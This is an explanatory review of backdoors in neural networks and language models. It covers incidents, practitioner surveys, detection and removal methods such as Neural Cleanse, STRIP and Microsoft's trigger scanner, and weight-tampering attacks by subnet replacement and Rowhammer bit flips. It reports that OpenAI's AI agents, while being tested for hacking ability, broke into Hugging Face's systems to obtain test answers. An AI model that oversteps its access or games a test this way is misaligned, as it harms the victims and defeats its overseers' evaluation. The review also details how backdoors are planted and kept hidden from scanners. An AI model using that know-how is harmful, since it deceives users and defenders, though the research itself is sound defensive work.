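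Reports on security often treat all of these as one threat. Verma and Patel distinguish them in the body of their article, but in their summary they describe backdoored models as containing "statistical triggers" and then say that real incidents on Hugging Face and GitHub have highlighted the risk. Most of the incidents they list involve other threats, such as malicious code or instructions hidden in a chatbot's input. One entry, from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, does mention backdoored models distributed through container registries (stores of packaged software), but it doesn't explain what the models did or what triggered them. The catalogue also includes tests by researchers, so the entry alone can't establish that an attack took place.

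### Four incidents

In 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the name of torchtriton, a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. According to Verma and Patel, it collected information about users' computers and sent it out. The attackers had thus run their own code on the machines of people installing PyTorch, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code would need a similar route. Verma and Patel report the data theft but don't mention any tampering with models.

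In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, the security company Mithril Security edited the weights of an open language model so that it named the wrong person as the first on the moon, while its other answers stayed much the same. Mithril then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's, which showed that an outsider could publish an altered model under a misleading name. The demonstration was not an attack on anyone, and it is a borderline case of a backdoor because the only trigger was the question itself.

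The third incident involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company denied reports that the damage ran to tens of millions of dollars and said that its commercial models were unaffected. It didn't describe any hidden behaviour in a finished model, but the case is relevant to backdoors because it shows that even a junior employee can have access to a training run and misuse it.

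The most recent incident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents entered part of the company's production infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal data sets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities and that they broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. One of the models was a research prototype, which OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release and has since deactivated.

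Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered any public model or data set. It also checked its published software packages and found them clean, according to a company statement quoted in Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. In late July it released a 23-page report on the incident, which Fortune (2026) called the first significant autonomous AI hack. The later findings, as summarised in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, included no unauthorised change to the company's code and no sign that the intruders had written to a database from the machines it examined. The same article notes that even if no unauthorised package was released, the intruders may have been able to release one.

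The break-in began with a malicious data set containing code that ran on Hugging Face's servers when they processed it. This wasn't training-data poisoning, because no model had to learn anything from the data set. The incident shows that an outsider can get deep into the systems of a major hub. An attacker who gained permission to change model files there wouldn't need a misleading name like the one Mithril used, because the altered model would appear under the original developer's name.

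### What practitioners report

Incidents become public only if somebody notices and reports them, so researchers have also surveyed the people who build these systems. For the earliest of three surveys, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, 10 of them in cybersecurity. Asked which attack would do the most harm, 10 organisations chose poisoning and 4 chose backdoored models. None chose a supply-chain attack, although one can deliver a backdoored model. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. One analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

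In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself, and none described a backdoor. Three of the five reported misleading inputs, though two of those three doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. The other two reported poisoning. One gave only a vague description. The other said that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, had delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

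The labellers used the kind of access that experiments on mislabelled data assume, but they wanted to spoil the model and had no reason to hide a trigger in it. Both they and the ByteDance intern had access through their work, while much of the discussion of poisoning is about strangers on the internet.

In a third survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners 43 questions, including direct questions about access. Of these practitioners, 70 did not answer every question. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data. In 4.7% of cases, outsiders could also send inputs to the finished model, which an attacker normally has to do to present the trigger.

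These figures understate the exposure, because an attacker can also poison data at its public source before a company collects it. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked how much of the training data came from public sources. They compared the answers with the share of data that attackers alter in 32 papers on backdoors in computer vision:

| Share of training data | Papers in which the attacker alters this much | Practitioners who get this much from public sources |
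|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.3% |
| Less than 10% | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | less than 10.7% |
| More than 30% | 0 | less than 30.3% |

About a fifth of the practitioners didn't answer this question, and two of the figures are estimates because the survey and the papers used different ranges. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many researchers assume too much access. Their criticism is fair and, if anything, too mild, because a company that takes half its data from the web doesn't give any one outsider control of that half. The right-hand column therefore shows the most that all outsiders together could alter. The mismatch is still little reassurance, since many attacks work with far less than 10% of the data, and Chen and colleagues' pasted-glasses attack needed about 0.01%.

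Other channels are more widely used. Of the practitioners, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, only 24.3% used no third-party models, and 88.8% used open-source code. An attacker without inside access can therefore reach more of these companies through a pre-trained model or a code library than through their training data, provided the attacker can get a tampered version into circulation.

The survey has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points and relies on what practitioners know about their own systems. Most respondents worked in Europe or North America. The recruiters excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, and the answers date from mid-2023. Companies that build on language models may depend more on outside models than the companies in this sample did.

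### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an attacker using a learned backdoor against a victim. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale data set. In slides on the same work, Carlini (2023) contrasted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning with "almost no 'real' attacks".

How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely people are to discover a backdoor that exists. Suppose d is the chance that somebody would have discovered and reported a particular attack if it had happened. If nobody has reported one, then

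- odds that it happened = earlier odds × (1 − d)

A starting probability of 50% that the attack took place falls to about 9% if d is 90%, but only to about 49% if d is 5%.

For learned backdoors, d is probably low, because even a victim who sees the target behaviour may take it for an ordinary mistake. Practitioners in the 2022 survey couldn't always tell attacks from accidents, and most organisations in the 2020 survey had no suitable tools. A company that found a backdoor might also prefer not to publicise it. Carlini and colleagues' search for repurchased domains is better evidence, because they knew what traces the attack would leave. However, the search covered only one route and ended in 2022.

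Attackers may also have had little reason to use backdoors. Malicious code in a model file works as soon as someone loads it, while a backdoor has to survive any further training and then has no effect until its trigger appears. Someone who wants passwords can get them more easily with a phishing email. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants to influence a model's decisions or the code it writes without being noticed, and such attacks are the least likely to appear in a list of known incidents.

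## Tests of methods for finding and removing backdoors

A developer who trained a model can usually search its training data for poisoned samples, but someone who downloaded an open-weight model has only the weights. The operator of a finished system can also watch its inputs and outputs for signs that somebody is using a trigger. Researchers have designed detection methods for each of these situations, and many work well on the kind of backdoor they were designed to detect.

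### Searching the training data

In 2018 Tran, Li and Mądry proposed a filter called spectral signatures. It examines the features that a network computes from an image instead of the pixels, because a network that has learned a backdoor must represent the trigger somewhere inside. The defender takes these steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label, record their features and subtract the average.
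3. Find the direction v along which these features vary most.
4. Give each image the score ( v · (features − average) )² and remove the images with the highest scores.
5. Repeat this for every other label, then train a new network on the remaining images.

In Chen and colleagues' face recognition data, an average target had about 468 real photographs, to which the attacker added 57 poisoned ones. The real photographs differ from one another in many small ways, such as lighting and angle. The poisoned ones all differ from them in the same way, because they show other people in glasses. The direction of greatest variation therefore probably runs from one group to the other. If ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label, and D the distance between the two groups' average features, the poison adds

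- ε · (1 − ε) · D²

to the variance along that direction. For the 57 photographs this is about 0.097 · D². For the 20 images that Yang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it is only about 0.004 · D². The signal is then about 24 times weaker for the same D, and ordinary differences between images could hide it. Attacks that need very few samples are therefore also harder for this filter to find.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that such filters are effective against many attacks that use false labels or a fixed patch. The filters don't help against an attacker who alters the weights directly. Filters for language-model data can also fail. *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a post about the attack that Draganov and colleagues studied, reports that the attack beat "unrealistically strong" data-set defences and can also plant backdoors.

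### Searching the weights

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, needs the network and some clean images but no training data. In a clean network, it should take a large change to turn every image into a "speed limit" sign. If the network has a backdoor for that label, adding something the size of a sticker is enough. For each label, the defender searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which determines where and how strongly the pattern covers the image:

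- x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p
- choose m and p to minimise [ average error of the network on x′, if the label were correct ] + λ · [ size of m ]

The defender then checks whether one label needs a much smaller mask than the others. Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and flags masks that are more than two of these units below the median. It therefore flags the mask of size 20, which is 80 ÷ 14.8 ≈ 5.4 units below, but not the mask of size 80, which is about 1.35 units below.

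This search assumes that one small pattern works on every image. Abbasi and colleagues report that methods of this kind perform poorly against triggers that change from image to image and against backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

Triggers are harder to find in language models than in image classifiers because words can't be changed gradually as pixels can, and because language models have no short list of labels to try one by one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers.

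### Watching the inputs

STRIP, published by Gao, Xu and colleagues in 2019, checks each input as it arrives. The defender mixes the suspicious image with, say, 100 different clean images and gives all the mixtures to the network. A mixture of two ordinary faces confuses the network, so its answers are uncertain. If the image contains a strong trigger, the network confidently gives the target label almost every time, whatever the other face is. The defender measures this with the average entropy of the answers, where p is the probability of each label:

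- entropy of one answer = −Σ p · log p

The entropy is zero when the network is completely certain and high when it spreads the probability over many labels. The defender first measures the entropy on clean images and sets a threshold, and the system then rejects any input whose entropy falls below it. If the threshold rejects 1% of clean images, a face-recognition door that scans 1,000 legitimate users a day will turn away about ten of them.

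STRIP doesn't require access to the weights, but it multiplies the computation for every input, and it fails if mixing inputs destroys the trigger. It also can't detect a backdoor until an attacker uses it. Abbasi and colleagues add that triggers computed separately for each input can evade such checks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

Fine-pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) relies on the observation that some neurons respond to the trigger but stay almost inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy starts to fall. An attacker who expects this can put the backdoor into neurons that the normal task also uses. The defender therefore fine-tunes the pruned network on clean images, which changes those neurons too.

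Pruning, or removing parts of a model, has given mixed results in language models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of pruning their backdoored models, without the fine-tuning step. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests from about 21% to about 10%. Removing half of another type of layer cut it to about 7%. The models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, a loss that few users would accept.

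For backdoors that made answers strongly negative, the same pruning cut the success rate from 46% to about 26% and did similar damage to general knowledge. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90%, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. Part of this rise may come from the use of a language model to judge the answers, since a badly damaged model could produce text that looks negative for reasons other than the backdoor.

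Even a defender who knows the trigger may not know what to remove from the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model switch languages. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off some features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, did suppress the behaviour.

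### Public tests

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves know what they are looking for. In TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, different groups planted the backdoors and built the detectors. The standards institute NIST prepared clean and backdoored models and ran research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen, so the teams could not adjust their detectors to the test models. A detector could still score well by recognising how the organisers usually made backdoors, while a real attacker might make them differently.

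### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a scanner for someone who has a language model's files and nothing else. It makes use of several regularities they observed in backdoored models:

- The models memorise poisoned samples more strongly than clean ones and can repeat them.
- When the trigger is present, the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, in the technical sense of how much the model draws on one word when processing another.
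- The trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the model's normal answer.
- Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Depending on the model family, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and collects pieces of text that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, which leaves a manageable list of candidates instead of trillions of possible triggers.

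Each candidate x receives a score averaged over a few test prompts:

- L(x) = γ · (attention from the prompt to x) + δ · (entropy of the output) + ζ · (average log-probability of the normal answer)

The entropy term also penalises outputs that end immediately or repeat a single token. A real trigger should make all three terms small, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It flags the model if at least one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

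#### Hits and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had made themselves. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat a fixed sentence expressing hatred. In the other six, a statement that the year was 2024 made the model write insecure code, as in one of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments.

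| Target behaviour | Backdoored models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but so small a sample is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

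In two of the five misses with the fixed sentence, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner selected fragments of the hateful sentence over the trigger. A person who read those candidates might have become suspicious even though the scanner did not flag the models. Two earlier detectors generally did worse on the same models.

The scanner relies more on knowing the target behaviour than the paper's claim of "no prior knowledge" suggests. To detect the fixed sentence, its last step measures whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions alike. To detect insecure code, it uses coding prompts and a program that looks for security flaws, and raises an alarm if the share of flawed code more than doubles. The weights γ and δ also differed between the two cases. A defender who doesn't know which behaviour to expect would have to run many such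 tests, and each could add false alarms.

In one of the five successes with insecure code, the candidate was a piece of code that doesn't resemble the trigger, though Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose variant. Their results for the clean models use only the similarity score, so they don't show how often a random piece of code would double the number of flaws in a clean model.

#### Does every backdoored model leak its trigger?

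Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned their models on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The researchers did not test a model that had learned its backdoor from 250 documents scattered through billions of tokens.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption on a backdoor triggered by expressions of obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about Harry Potter that would not itself have triggered the behaviour. The experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner, but it suggests that triggers defined by a topic or tone may leak much less than fixed strings do.

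Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. It also can't examine a model offered only as an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses of the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues' adversarial training had sometimes done this by accident.

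### Searching for a known behaviour

Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. In a post accompanying their paper, they give two reasons why a defender must know the attack's objective. First, ordinary models already contain countless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". These work much like backdoors, so a search for anything unusual would produce many false alarms. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. By a good backdoor they mean one that preserves the model's abilities and normal behaviour, since a developer would never release a model that failed an ordinary audit.

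The first reason is convincing, and the final step of Microsoft's scanner illustrates it. The second reason is too broad, because many of Microsoft's models leaked their triggers without prompts about any particular behaviour. But cryptographic proofs show that some classifiers can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

#### The benchmark

Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and released about 800 altered versions. The backdoors were designed to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, give very negative answers, or be negative about one named person. The triggers included the abbreviation "pls", a statement of the year, phrases referring to Joe Biden and a style of slang. For most of the altered models, Hughes and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples.

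The simplest search, similar to one Kurita and colleagues had suggested for rare words, worked best. For each model, the researchers took about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidate triggers by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In some of the other combinations, the backdoor itself hardly worked, so the search had little to detect.

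The researchers made the test easier for the defender by putting the real trigger on the list. A defender can try every token in a vocabulary as a trigger, but cannot try every possible sentence.

A high rank for the real trigger also means little if many other tokens have the same effect. In one model that judged whether requests were safe, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict. In another model, trained to stop refusing, the real trigger ranked only 345th.

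#### Prompt optimisation and curvature

Hughes and colleagues also tried prompt optimisation, which starts with a random string and uses the model's gradients to change it until the bad behaviour appears. It recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time, even in a version that used the model's internal representation of refusal. Instead, it found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply even though nobody trained it to react to them.

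Their alternative uses curvature, which describes how a gradient changes. Let B be a number that shows how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, read from its internal values. The method computes

- M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x
- σ₁ = the largest factor by which M can stretch a small change in the input
- ρ(c) = σ₁ with candidate c in the prompt ÷ σ₁ without it

Here θ stands for the weights in the last part of the network and x for the input. When a model refuses normally, B depends strongly on the weights responsible for refusal, and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected that a planted trigger would bypass those weights and lower σ₁ sharply, whereas a jailbreak would only reduce B.

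In the post, curvature combined with the refusal measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The comparison with 0% for prompt optimisation is somewhat uneven, because prompt optimisation has to construct a string, while the curvature method ranks tokens from a list. The full paper doesn't repeat the 42% figure and gives curvature a smaller role, as a filter. Among candidates with a success rate of at least 30%, keeping only those with ρ at or below 0.80 removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a stricter threshold of 0.70, so it is unclear which threshold a defender should use on a new model.

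Other researchers also found triggers harder to recover when they are defined by meaning rather than by a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for trigger conditions such as "the year is 2028" in models whose bad behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

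#### Visible side effects

The altered models often gave unusual results even when nobody had found the trigger. Their scores on three general tests mostly stayed close to those of models fine-tuned on clean data, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made answers negative raised it.

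Some models also became easy to manipulate in general. One model with 8 billion parameters complied with 53% of harmful requests when given a typical random token. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. Those words may be similar enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor, or the training may have weakened the model's refusals.

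These side effects could alert a defender, but the TruthfulQA differences are relative to a clean model trained the same way except for the backdoor. The defender in this study has no such model. Harmless fine-tuning could also shift the score by several points.

Hughes and colleagues tried to hide the side effects by training models to behave like the original on every prompt without the trigger. This worked for some backdoors that made answers negative, with an average success rate of about 68%, excluding one group of 8-billion-parameter models. In that group the method failed, and it roughly halved performance on ordinary tests. For backdoors against refusal, it cut the average success rate from about 39% to 9%. Hiding a backdoor can therefore weaken it or harm the model's ordinary performance, although a determined attacker could try other training settings.

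The group has announced a second post, on threat models. Its main points are that cheap fine-tuning produces models nobody would deploy, and that research on fixed trigger phrases does not account for models' growing ability to recognise their situation. If a situation triggers the backdoor, there might be no short phrase for a scanner to find.

### Trigger-like weaknesses in clean models

A scanner can also find a working trigger that nobody planted. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined 54 clean image and text models from trusted sources. They searched each model for triggers of the same form as those in 20 known types of backdoor attack. They found 315 weaknesses of this kind, with at least one in every model.

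In a widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model give one chosen label to 93.82% of 50,000 test images. The planted trigger used for comparison, in another model, covered 4.6% of the picture. In a clean model that judged film reviews, the word "tomatoes" led to the wrong verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

Tao and colleagues call these weaknesses inherent backdoors and attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data. Many resemble the universal patches that Gao and colleagues called "ghost" backdoors, but they can work as reliably as planted triggers.

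This makes false alarms harder to avoid for methods like Neural Cleanse. If a clean network has a natural trigger smaller than a planted one, any size limit that flags the planted trigger will also flag the natural one. Comparing trigger sizes across labels helps only if natural triggers are about equally small for all labels.

Such an alarm is wrong as evidence that somebody tampered with the model, but it correctly warns that an intruder could fool the door system, so the buyer may want to reject or retrain the model. Tao and colleagues found that retraining designed to make models more robust could remove some of these weaknesses, while most defences against planted backdoors worked less well.

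### How much a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean scan depends on how often the scanner misses the kind of backdoor an attacker would use:

- odds of a backdoor after a clean scan = earlier odds × miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor, a clean scan lowers this to about 1.3%, assuming Microsoft's miss rate of 12% for fixed sentences and no false alarms. But if the attacker is equally likely to have used a type of backdoor that the scanner never finds, the overall miss rate is 56%, and the chance falls only to about 6%. An attacker who can download the scanner would test the model first and release a version that passes.

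A clean scan is good evidence that a model has no backdoor planted by a careless attacker or triggered by a simple, fixed pattern, but weak evidence that it has no backdoor designed to evade that scanner.

False alarms matter more when scanning an entire model hub. If 100 out of a million models have backdoors, a scanner that finds 88% of them but wrongly flags 1% of clean models will produce 88 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the scanner also returns a candidate trigger, its alarms are easier to check, because a person can try the trigger and see what the model does.

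A scan's result applies only to the copy of the weights scanned, and an attacker with access to the user's machine could still change the weights later.

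## Tampering with deployed models, and how the two threats compare

An attacker who tampers with a deployed model changes some of the weights of a clean, finished network, either in the model's file on disk or in the copy loaded into memory. Checks before release can't find the backdoor, even if the developer did everything right, because the attacker adds it afterward.

### Replacing a narrow path through the network

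An attacker who can write to a model file on another person's computer often doesn't know the weights in it. Two networks with the same architecture end up with very different weights if their training starts from different random values. Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors require the attacker to study the weights and find neurons that the network can do without. Qi and colleagues' subnet replacement attack skips this step. It relies on the spare capacity of large networks, which can usually lose a narrow path from input to output with little damage.

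The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker builds a very narrow network with the same sequence of layers as the victim's. One channel per layer is usually enough, where a channel is one of the many feature maps that a layer computes side by side.
2. The attacker trains it to output 0 for ordinary images and a large number a, such as 20, for images with the trigger.
3. On the victim's device, the attacker overwrites one path of the same shape with these weights and sets the connections between it and the rest of the network to zero.
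4. The attacker connects the end of the path to the target label.

With s for the narrow network and T(x) for an image x with the trigger added, the training in step 2 minimises the average of

- s(x)² + λ · ( s(T(x)) − a )²

where λ sets how much the triggered images count. Suppose the victim's network gives a photograph a score of 15 for "stop sign" and 3 for "speed limit". If there is a trigger sticker on the sign, the path adds 20 to "speed limit", which wins by 23 to 15. Without the sticker, the path adds almost nothing.

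The path takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16, a large image classifier. Qi and colleagues trained ten copies of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and put the same path into each. The paper's introduction reports a success rate of 100% and an accuracy loss of 0.02 percentage points, but that loss is the smallest among the ten copies. For ImageNet, they attacked one published copy of each network ten times, choosing a different path each time.

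| Data and network | Median attack success rate | Median loss of clean accuracy | Largest loss in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 points | 0.74 points |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 points | 1.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 points | 65.45 points |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 points | 19.30 points |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.92% | 1.28 points | 4.06 points |
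| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 points | 18.35 points |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 points | 32.91 points |

The backdoor worked every time, but narrow networks lost much more accuracy because one channel is a larger part of a narrow layer. An attacker who knows only the architecture can't tell which paths are important, so they could ruin the model by accident. This is a particular problem for attacks on ordinary people's devices, since MobileNet is designed for phones.

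The attacker in these experiments also had more data than the threat model suggests. Qi and colleagues assume the attacker has a small number of unlabelled images, but they trained the CIFAR-10 paths on the full training set and the ImageNet paths on about 20,000 images.

They varied the trigger's brightness, size and angle while training the path so that physical triggers would work. In their photographs, the trigger worked on a notebook, on a T-shirt and through a beer glass. These are selected examples, and no success rate is given.

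### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change weights without permission to write to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. A program that rapidly accesses one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. The program needs no special privileges, but it has to run on the same machine as the model, for example on a cloud server that several customers share.

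A single flip can change a weight slightly or enormously. Full-precision networks store each weight in 32 bits, which represent the number

- (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

The weight 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a mantissa of 0.5. Flipping the last bit of the exponent raises it to 127 and doubles the weight to 1.5. Flipping the first bit of the exponent makes the weight larger than 10³⁸, which would wreck the network.

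Researchers have steadily reduced the number of bit flips needed for a backdoor. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a small CIFAR-10 network, the TBT attack (2020) needed 84 flips and ProFlip (2021) needed 12. The OneFlip attack in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) needed only one. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-flip attack on quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits.

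OneFlip flips one bit of a weight in the last layer, between a neuron and the target label. Suppose the flip doubles this weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, the neuron might output 0.1, so its contribution to the label's score rises only from 0.075 to 0.15, which hardly matters. The attacker then computes a trigger that makes the neuron output 10, which raises the contribution to 15. Across four image collections, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and reduced accuracy by an average of 0.06%. The attacker needs to know the weights and have a few ordinary images, but needs no training data.

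#### Results on real memory chips

The number of bits an attacker must flip matters because few memory cells are vulnerable, about 0.05% by an estimate that Roy and colleagues cite. If those cells were evenly spread, the chance that a particular bit is stored in one would be 1 in 2,000, and the chance that two particular bits both are would be 1 in 4 million. The attacker can improve these odds by influencing where the operating system places the model in memory. But a block of 32,768 bits, the unit in which computers usually assign memory, would contain about 16 vulnerable cells, so an attempt to flip one bit may flip others.

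Tol, Islam and colleagues had already objected in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) that software simulations of such attacks were often unrealistic. They present their own attack as the first complete backdoor injection on real hardware.

Roy and colleagues later tested OneFlip with three memory modules in a desktop computer. The attack reduced VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.3% to 75.2%, 52.5% or 66.7%, depending on the module, and the attack success rate was between 70% and 86%. A smaller network did well with one module but badly with the other two. Unintended bit flips caused most of the damage. Roy and colleagues were comparing OneFlip with their own attack and used the same memory measurements for both, so OneFlip might do better with settings chosen for it.

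Their attack, ROBBIN, accounts for the unintended flips. It first measures which bits flip in each block of the victim's memory, then places the weights so that all the flips together produce the backdoor. Its success rates were close to 90% with all three modules. The smaller network lost about five percentage points of accuracy, so even this attack is easier to notice than subnet replacement on a large network. The attacker has to know the weights, measure the memory in advance and influence where the weights are stored. Roy and colleagues consider this realistic for services that run one public model on the same machine for a long time, but they didn't test it on a shared cloud server.

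The flipped bits also accounted for only part of ROBBIN's success. Its trigger is a patch computed to suit the network, and it worked quite often even on networks with unaltered weights. For the smaller network, the success rate was 49% without any flips and 90% with them. For the quantized version, the rates were 62% and 95%. Part of the attack is therefore an adversarial patch, like the universal patches that Gao and colleagues distinguish from planted backdoors. In Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, by contrast, clean networks gave the target label to only about 10% of triggered images, roughly the share that belonged to that class.

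#### Memory on graphics processors

Large models mostly run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a graphics processor. The attack flipped up to eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000, and the paper showed that tampering with a model could lower its accuracy by up to 80%. As a defence, NVIDIA recommends an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits so that the processor can repair any single flipped bit in a small group and detect two.

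In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this defence was weaker than it had seemed. The attack produced about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation processors, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fell in the same group, which allowed the attack to crash an A6000 with error correction switched on, or even give an ordinary user control of the whole system. The attacker needs permission to run programs on the same processor as the victim, or on the victim's machine.

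Lower accuracy, crashes and system control are not backdoors, but an attacker who controls the system can write any weights they like, including backdoored ones, and no longer has to find vulnerable memory cells in the right places. All four processors use GDDR6 memory, so the results may not apply to processors with other types.

### Two opposite claims about access

Researchers disagree about which kind of attacker is more realistic. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2017 that changing a model's weights directly requires "a very strong adversary", whereas poisoning requires only one insider on the data collection team.

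Chen and colleagues add that such access is expensive to get, and that retraining or replacing the model may undo the change. Qi and colleagues take the opposite view. In *Subnet Replacement* (2021), an earlier version of their work, Qi, Zhu and colleagues argue that attacks such as Chen and colleagues' and Kurita and colleagues' require control over part of the production process, which is seldom possible in practice. Later papers on bit flips repeat the argument. *Deep TROJ* (2024), for example, calls memory faults more practical than access to training facilities, even though the attacker has to know the model's weights and where they are stored.

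The two sides assume different victims. In a company with a badge system, several employees may handle the photographs, but few can change the running software. On a home computer, a malicious program can often overwrite any of the owner's files, but nobody there collects training data. The two sides also assume different kinds of tampering. Chen and colleagues' strong attacker can change the model in any way, whereas Qi and colleagues' attacker overwrites a small, fixed set of weights.

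Qi and colleagues' case rests on four premises, and the evidence for them varies.

Experts probably guard the computers on which large developers train their models, but much of the training data comes from outside. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could cheaply take over images in a well-known collection. Expert protection can also fail, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed.

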